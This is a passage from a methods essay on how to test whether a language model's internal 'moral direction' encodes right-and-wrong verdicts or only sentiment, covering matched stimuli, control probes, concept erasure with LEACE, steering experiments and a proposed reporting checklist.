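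The Reddit labels don't separate praise from blame, either. Yu and colleagues didn't need that distinction to check whether a direction picks out a foundation, but testing a verdict would require new labels. An older collection of 35,108 tweets labels virtues and vices separately, for example as care and harm. However, the labels in both collections describe the moral concern in the text, and a writer can express concern about harm while defending the person who caused it.

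Valence norms are large and easy to use. According to the survey *Sentiment Analysis* (2020), two widely used English lists are one by Amy Warriner and colleagues, with about 14,000 terms, and NRC-VAD, with about 20,000. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024) reports that Warriner's participants rated how happy or unhappy they felt while reading each word. Those ratings are suitable for matching pleasantness, but they include reactions to wrongdoing. For example, "rapist" scores 1.3 out of 9, compared with 8.5 for "vacation".

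Word scores also don't add up to the valence of a sentence. "The storm missed the village" contains "storm" but is good news. *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* (2024) used ChatGPT-4o to estimate valence for phrases that the norms don't cover, after trying out instructions on 13,914 of the Warriner words. Such estimates can help sort a first draft, but they shouldn't replace human ratings in the final set, because moral content may influence a language model's valence scores, as it did some models' judgments of grammar and price.

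### When harm is the reason

Sentences about painful right acts or pleasant wrongs are hard to find as well as hard to write. Such acts were almost absent from Shirai and Watanabe's 389 episodes, although nobody had designed the collection to exclude them. The least pleasant of the 149 episodes of moral behavior averaged 4.66 for valence, just below the midpoint of 5, and the most pleasant of the 151 violations averaged 5.17. Across all 389 episodes, valence and morality correlated at 0.96.

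That figure describes averages over many raters. According to *The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)*, a collection of pictures with separate ratings for valence and morality, correlations between such averages need not hold within any one person. The mixed kinds also exist. In *Anticipatory Stress Increases Deontological Inclinations*, participants were given dilemmas in which an act breaks a norm but does more good than harm, and they judged separately how pleasant each dilemma was and whether the act was appropriate. Such dilemmas can supply painful right acts if the set includes only those on which nearly everyone agrees.

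A deeper objection is that unpleasantness and wrongness are linked through harm, which is unpleasant to read about and is one of the main reasons acts are wrong. In Shirai and Watanabe's collection, even the mildest harm episode (2.63) was rated slightly more unpleasant than the worst misfortune without moral content (2.64). A direction completely unaffected by suffering would hardly represent right and wrong as people understand them.

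Forcing verdict to be independent of valence in the test sentences can distort the verdict direction. Suppose a sentence's valence is $V = P - H$, where $H$ is the harm the act causes and $P$ is incidental pleasantness, such as good weather. If right and wrong acts have the same average valence and the same average pleasantness, they must also cause the same average harm. A verdict direction found from these sentences then reflects only other reasons, such as deception and broken promises, and may leave out much of what makes an assault wrong.

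The writer could instead let the wrong acts cause more harm and make up for it with sunshine. If the right acts average zero on both and the wrong acts average one on both, valence is equal, but the difference in $(H, P)$ is

$$(0,0)-(1,1)=(-1,-1)$$

Matching total valence can introduce a new error. If sentences about harmful acts are balanced with pleasant details such as sunshine, and the model represents harm and weather separately, the resulting direction would place sunshine on the bad side.

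It is therefore better to make only incidental pleasantness independent of the verdict. Harm can be handled by keeping the injury the same and changing its cause. For example, a surgeon cuts a boy's leg to remove a tumour, a man cuts it to win a bet, or the boy falls and cuts it on a broken window. The wound is the same, but the surgeon's act is right, the man's is wrong, and in the third case nobody has done anything. A direction that separates the man's case from the other two can't be responding to injury alone.

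The three sentences still won't be equally unpleasant, because a deliberate injury is worse to read about than an accident. Making the accident bloodier would equalise the ratings, but it would also add harm that has nothing to do with the verdict.

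## Which tests show that a direction carries a moral verdict?

Well-matched sentences are useful only if researchers test the direction against them. The table lists six tests worth running, from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What counts as passing | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New words and sources | The direction separates right from wrong in sentences with unfamiliar words, topics and authors | Valence, because new moral words have much the same tone as old ones |
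| Shuffled labels | The direction does clearly better than directions built from shuffled labels | Which property of the texts the real labels track |
| Regression on both ratings | Scores rise with the verdict at equal valence, and hardly change with valence at equal verdict | Whether the model uses the direction |
| Matched non-moral directions | The moral direction ranks a painful right act above a pleasant wrong, and directions for sentiment or manners don't | Any property for which nobody built a direction |
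| Removal of sentiment | What remains separates right from wrong equally well among pleasant and painful acts | Traces of sentiment that a linear method can't detect |
| Intervention | Moving the moral direction changes verdicts but not sentiment ratings, and moving a sentiment direction does the reverse | Whether this holds for other prompts and models |

### New words and new sources

A probe can perform badly on data unlike its training data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, using the last token's hidden state in seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new requests from the training datasets. On two datasets of harmful requests they had not been trained on, they identified between 0% and 43% of the requests as harmful.

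Vocabulary and phrasing explain much of the failure. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was 84% to 100% accurate on the original collections. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o make harmful requests harmless while keeping their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these requests as harmful. After GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

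The results near 0% probably make the probes look worse than they are. Both unfamiliar collections contained only harmful requests, so a badly placed threshold could miss nearly all of them even if the probe ranked harmful requests above harmless ones. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) measured the ranking instead. David and Fomin left out one of 13 collections at a time, trained on the others, and checked how often a harmful request from the missing collection scored above a harmless one. For one collection that Wang and colleagues also used, a Llama-3.1-8B probe ranked 81% of such pairs correctly, and 91% when an added instruction told the model to classify the request. The more varied training data may have helped too. But David and Fomin do not claim that their probe reads harmfulness itself.

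A moral direction should be tested on sentences that differ from those used to find it. If the original sentences contained "cruel" and "honest", the test sentences should use other thick words or none, and some should be by other authors. The direction should also clearly outperform a word-counting classifier trained on the original sentences.

Tests should also check how a probe responds to single words. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) made harmful statements safe by adding "not" and, as a control, added the meaningless string "ttt" instead. A probe that reacts the same way to both is responding to the edit rather than the meaning.

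### Shuffled labels

A probe with many adjustable weights can fit labels that mean nothing. The moral probes in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, for example, had 2,048 coordinates and only 64 training sentences each, enough freedom to fit almost any labelling of those sentences. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training a second probe on random labels and reporting the difference, which they call *selectivity*:

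$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real labels}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{random labels}}$$

In a control task, each word gets one random label and keeps it wherever it appears. A moral version could give a random label to each kind of act, such as shoplifting or donating blood. If a probe predicts the real labels of new sentences with 85% accuracy and the random labels with 80%, most of its success comes from recognising the acts.

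Critics have found two problems with this control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb but has only one label in the control task, which makes the task unnaturally easy to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially in a model with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the hidden states as well as the probe, so selectivity isn't a pure correction for memorising.

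Neither version checks for valence, but a different shuffle can. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes could similarly have predicted success from a hidden state's position in the text alone. The paper's control shuffles labels only among states at the same position, so each position keeps its success rate.

The equivalent control for moral verdicts shuffles the labels only among sentences with similar valence. Suppose 80% of the pleasant sentences describe right acts and 80% of the unpleasant ones describe wrong acts. A probe that uses only valence scores 80% on the real labels, and a control probe can also score 80% on the shuffled ones, so selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is zero. A perfect verdict probe scores 100% on the real labels, so its selectivity is 20 points.

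A difference of means has no weights to adjust, so memorising is less of a concern. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) recommends comparing such a direction both with directions from shuffled labels and with random directions. The two controls differ more in their spread than in their averages, so the raw gap between a score and a control's average can mislead. It is better to divide the gap by the control's standard deviation:

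$$z = \frac{\text{score} - \text{average}_{\text{control}}}{\text{standard deviation}_{\text{control}}}$$

### Regression on verdict and valence

If people have rated every test sentence for both properties, a regression can estimate how much of each the direction carries. For sentence $i$, with score $s_i$, verdict rating $M_i$ and valence rating $V_i$, the model is

$$s_i = \beta_0 + \beta_M M_i + \beta_V V_i + \varepsilon_i$$

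The toy direction from the first section would get $\beta_M = 0.8$ and $\beta_V = 0.6$, which shows that it is a mixture. A verdict direction should have a clearly positive $\beta_M$ and a $\beta_V$ close to zero. Researchers can also add moral relevance, sentence length and the presence of thick words as predictors.

The more strongly the two ratings are correlated, the harder it is to separate their effects in the regression. A correlation of $r$ multiplies the uncertainty of both coefficients by $1/\sqrt{1-r^2}$. This factor is 1.2 for the rewritten grammar sentences of Cho and colleagues, where the correlation is 0.57, and 3.6 for Shirai and Watanabe's episodes, where it is 0.96.

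Errors in the ratings are a worse problem, because they bias the result. Imagine a direction that reads nothing but valence. If valence ratings are slightly noisy, the verdict ratings contain extra information about the true valence, and the regression gives them credit for it. With all variables scaled to a standard deviation of one, and a share $\lambda$ of the variation in valence ratings reflecting true valence, the verdict coefficient comes out as

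$$\beta_M = \frac{r(1-\lambda)}{1-r^2\lambda}$$

When verdict and sentiment correlate at $r = 0.96$ and the sentiment ratings are highly reliable ($\lambda = 0.95$), the regression gives a verdict coefficient of 0.39, even though the direction carries no verdict. The coefficient falls to 0.04 at $r = 0.57$ and to zero in a fully crossed set, where $r = 0$. A regression on ordinary moral sentences can therefore show a convincing verdict effect where none exists, and only crossed sentences prevent this.

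### Matched directions and cosine similarity

A moral direction's results are easier to interpret alongside those of other directions built with the same method and the same number of sentences. The non-moral battery in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* is a good example to follow, though it lacks several emotional contrasts. The most useful comparisons for identifying a moral verdict are a sentiment direction built from sentences about weather and luck, and a direction built from sentences about good and bad manners. All three directions can be tested on the painful right acts and pleasant wrong acts from the crossed set. If the manners direction separates right from wrong as well as the moral direction does, both may carry approval of conduct in general.

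Many studies compare directions only by their cosine, which is weak evidence for two reasons besides the shared components discussed earlier. First, noise lowers it. If two estimates of the same direction from separate halves of the data have a cosine of $\rho$, and the noise is random, then for two directions at a true angle $\theta$ we should expect to see about

$$\cos\theta_{\text{observed}} \approx \sqrt{\rho_1\rho_2}\,\cos\theta$$

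With $\rho_1 = \rho_2 = 0.5$, a moral direction and a sentiment direction that are identical would have a measured cosine of only 0.5. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* checks for noise by recomputing the direction on 200 random resamples of the training pairs. It treats a direction as stable if the recomputed versions have an average cosine above 0.8 with the original.

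The second reason is that a cosine ignores how much texts vary along each axis. A direction with coordinates (0.995, 0.1) on the verdict and valence axes has a cosine of only 0.1 with the valence axis. But if texts vary ten times as much in valence as in verdict, valence still accounts for about half of the variation in scores along that direction.

### Erasing sentiment

Another test is to remove sentiment from the hidden states and see whether the moral direction still works. The standard tool is *LEACE*, short for least-squares concept erasure, which Belrose and colleagues (2023) introduced in *LEACE*. It replaces each hidden state $h$ with

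$$r(h) = h - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{-1/2}(h-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average hidden state and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the coordinates vary together. The formula rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in all directions, uses $P$ to isolate the part that correlates with the label, then undoes the rescaling on that part and subtracts it. For a two-way label such as pleasant or unpleasant, this removes a single direction.

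After LEACE removes valence, pleasant and unpleasant texts have the same average hidden state. Belrose and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to no linear classifier being able to predict the label better than a constant guess, by any convex measure of error. A linear classifier's average error on a class is at least its error on the class average, so when the averages are identical, its overall error can't be lower than that of the best constant guess. No linear method with this guarantee changes the hidden states less than LEACE does. LEACE also accepts continuous valence ratings, in which case the guarantee covers least-squares predictions.

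When researchers judge how much a model relies on a concept by how much erasing it harms performance, the erasure should change the activations as little as possible. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of LLaMA-7B. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces left it at 0.69. A cruder method that also stops linear classifiers from detecting parts of speech raised the error to 3.24, so it would have exaggerated how much the model depends on them. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses LEACE to erase sentiment from BERT and compares the results with random erasures of the same size.

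The guarantee covers only linear boundaries. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an example in which a curved boundary still separates the two groups after LEACE. The guarantee also applies only to the texts used to fit the eraser, so some sentiment will remain in new texts, especially if the fitting set was small.

### How removing sentiment can go wrong

The most serious difficulty is that ordinary pleasant texts mostly describe right acts. Suppose seven-eighths of the pleasant texts describe right acts and seven-eighths of the unpleasant ones describe wrong acts. In the coordinates of the toy example, the two averages are (0.75, 1) and (−0.75, −1). Their difference is (1.5, 2), so the estimated sentiment direction is (0.6, 0.8), which has a large verdict component of 0.6.

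The toy moral direction was (2, 1.5). Removing the estimated sentiment direction from it leaves

$$(2, 1.5) - (2\times0.6 + 1.5\times0.8)\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0.56, -0.42)$$

or (0.8, −0.6) at unit length. The second coordinate is now negative, so the corrected direction favors pain.

| Act | Score before removal | Score after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant and right (1, 1) | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Painful and right (1, −1) | 0.2 | 1.4 |
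| Pleasant and wrong (−1, 1) | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| Painful and wrong (−1, −1) | −1.4 | −0.2 |

The removal reversed the bias instead of reducing it. If the pleasure and pain are 50% stronger, a pleasant right act scores −0.1 and a painful wrong one scores 0.1. A researcher who checked only that the new direction does not overlap with the sentiment direction would think the removal had worked perfectly.

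A more sophisticated eraser doesn't help. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that when two labels are associated, erasing one from the whole population must either destroy the linear signal for the other or leave some of the erased property behind within its classes. In moral terms, let $\beta$ be the share of pleasant texts that describe right acts minus the share of unpleasant texts that do, here 0.875 − 0.125 = 0.75. Take a score that depends only on the verdict, with a gap $g$ between right and wrong. On average, it is higher for pleasant texts by

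$$\beta g$$

LEACE makes these averages equal, so either $g$ is zero and the verdict has been removed, or painful acts must score higher than pleasant ones with the same verdict. In the toy example, LEACE leaves the same (0.8, −0.6) pattern as the simple subtraction.

He and colleagues recommend erasing the unwanted property within each class. For morality, that means removing the difference between pleasant and painful acts separately among right acts and among wrong acts. They tested this on chest X-rays, where 88% of the images with a chest tube also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. LEACE made the diagnosis harder to read from the model's vectors but left the tube detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Erasing within each diagnosis restored most of the lost accuracy and left about as much detectable information about the tube as LEACE had. A crossed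 set of sentences also avoids the problem, because it makes $\beta$ zero.

Avitan and Goldberg (2026), in *MANCE*, warn that erasing a concept can damage others that correlate with it. Harm is an example because it is both unpleasant and a reason why acts are wrong.

### Changing verdicts but not sentiment ratings

The strongest evidence comes from a *double dissociation*, a term from psychology. Shifting activations along the moral direction should change a model's verdicts but leave its sentiment ratings of the same sentences alone, and shifting them along a sentiment direction should do the opposite. The first result isn't enough by itself, because verdicts may simply be easier to disturb than sentiment ratings.

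*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this design. Earlier research had found a direction that makes chat models refuse requests, and people often took it to represent harmfulness. The paper examines harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. The hidden states grouped by harmfulness at the last token of the request. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn, they grouped by whether the model would refuse.

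Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone weren't enough to distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no, so that the word that sounds like a refusal meant the request was harmless. For a request to make a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, Zhao and colleagues report that the refusal direction produced "No". The refusal direction evidently promotes words of refusal rather than a judgment that the request is harmful.

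The experiment does not quite show a double dissociation, because the harmfulness direction changes both the judgment and the refusals. In Llama 2, both directions can cause refusal even though the cosine between them is only about 0.1, so a low cosine does not show that two directions have separate effects. The experiment also does not separate harmfulness from unpleasantness or from the vocabulary of dangerous requests, which Wang and colleagues found to be a strong cue.

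Researchers can check whether a direction merely promotes "yes" by steering the model along it and asking both "Was this right?" and "Was this wrong?" More "yes" answers to both questions would shift one verdict toward approval and the other toward disapproval. Researchers should also ask how pleasant each event is, to see whether steering changes sentiment ratings. A weak push may leave those ratings unchanged only because it has little effect on anything. One solution is to choose strengths at which the moral direction changes verdicts as much as the sentiment direction changes sentiment ratings, and then compare each direction's effect on the other measure.

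Ablation needs a further check, because removing a direction may not remove the information. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives a minimal example in which a model writes a quantity $y$ twice:

$$h = (y, y) \;\longrightarrow\; h' = (0, y)$$

A probe that reads the first coordinate fails after the ablation, but a new probe can read $y$ from the second. Jiang trained small models on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones, and found that new probes nearly always recovered the original accuracy. On two of the tasks, the models lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy when Jiang removed one direction. Removing up to 100 directions, one after another, made the models lose 78% to 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten cases, compared with at most 4% for random subspaces of the same size. Ablating only one direction would have wrongly suggested that the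 models hardly used the information.

A difference of means is safer to remove than a probe direction. In Jiang's example it points along (1, 1), so removing it erases both copies. A theorem by Belrose and colleagues implies that, after the removal, no linear classifier can recover the distinction on the texts used to compute the difference. The removal may still fail on other texts or prompts, which could be one reason ordinary ablation of the moral direction was unreliable for Cho and colleagues. They suspect that models may represent morality redundantly, and fitting a new probe after the ablation would test this.

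### Null results and selection

Several of these tests require an effect to be close to zero, such as the effect of valence when the verdict is held constant. A non-significant result doesn't show that the effect is close to zero, because a small or noisy experiment will often miss a real effect. For example, a valence coefficient of 0.02 with a confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.19 isn't significantly different from zero, but the true effect could still be large enough to matter.

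An *equivalence test* solves this by checking whether the effect is smaller than a margin that the researchers chose in advance. It runs two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin, and the result passes only if both ends can be ruled out. David and Fomin used a margin of 2 percentage points to compare two added instructions, one to label a request as malicious or benign and the other just to answer with a meaningless "A" or "B". In Llama and Gemma, the resulting probes ranked requests equally well within that margin (p = 0.004 and 0.005). With a margin of 0.1, the test would correctly leave the question open for the 0.02 coefficient above.

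Choosing the best result from many tests creates the opposite danger, of finding an effect that isn't there. If a researcher tries 32 layers and none carries a verdict, the best layer will still score about two standard errors above chance on average (assuming the layers' errors are independent). Liga and colleagues found that components look more specific than they are when tested on the same items used to choose them. Researchers can avoid this problem by building the direction on one set of sentences, choosing the layer and steering strength on a second, and reporting results on a third. The sets shouldn't share topics or templates, because a reworded training sentence is not really a new item.

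### What published studies have passed

| Study | Tests passed, at least in part | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | Agreement with people's ratings of 464 new scenarios; no response to animal size, temperature or wetness | No check of the direction against sentiment |
| *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* | New sentence pairs; a matched non-moral battery | Moral and neutral sentences only; no emotional controls |
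| Yu and colleagues | Modest success on Reddit posts; breaches of convention as controls | No right acts |
| Hu and colleagues | Transfer between English and Chinese for some categories | Virtuous endings are mostly more pleasant |
| La Cava and Tagarelli | Larger effect on choices than a favourable non-moral direction | Good deeds against neutral ones only |
| Xu and colleagues | Accurate probes within each part of the benchmark | Failed on reworded scenarios; steering didn't improve ethical accuracy |
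| Liga and colleagues | Separate selection and test pairs; matched controls; a margin set in advance | Their direction shifted evaluations of every kind |

Xu and colleagues chose not to use random-label controls. They argued that probes relying on surface cues would transfer equally well to every part of the benchmark, and that their own probes transferred unevenly. But probes relying on surface cues could also transfer unevenly, because each part has its own wording.

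None of these studies regressed a direction's scores on human ratings of both verdict and valence, and none showed a double dissociation between verdicts and sentiment ratings.

### A proposed reporting checklist

This checklist is a proposal, not an established standard. A study that claims to have found a moral direction should:

1. Publish the texts behind the direction, with ratings for verdict, valence and moral relevance.
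2. Name the model, layer, token and method, and explain how the researchers chose them.
3. Give results for new words, topics and sources next to those of a word-counting classifier.
4. Compare the direction with random directions and shuffled labels, including labels shuffled among texts of similar valence.
5. Report both regression coefficients, their confidence intervals and the correlation between the two ratings.
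6. Show scores for pleasant and painful acts separately, before and after removing sentiment.
7. Report what each intervention does to verdicts, sentiment ratings and unrelated answers, with random interventions of equal size, and fit a new probe after any ablation.
8. State the equivalence margins and the division of items, and confirm that both were fixed before the test.
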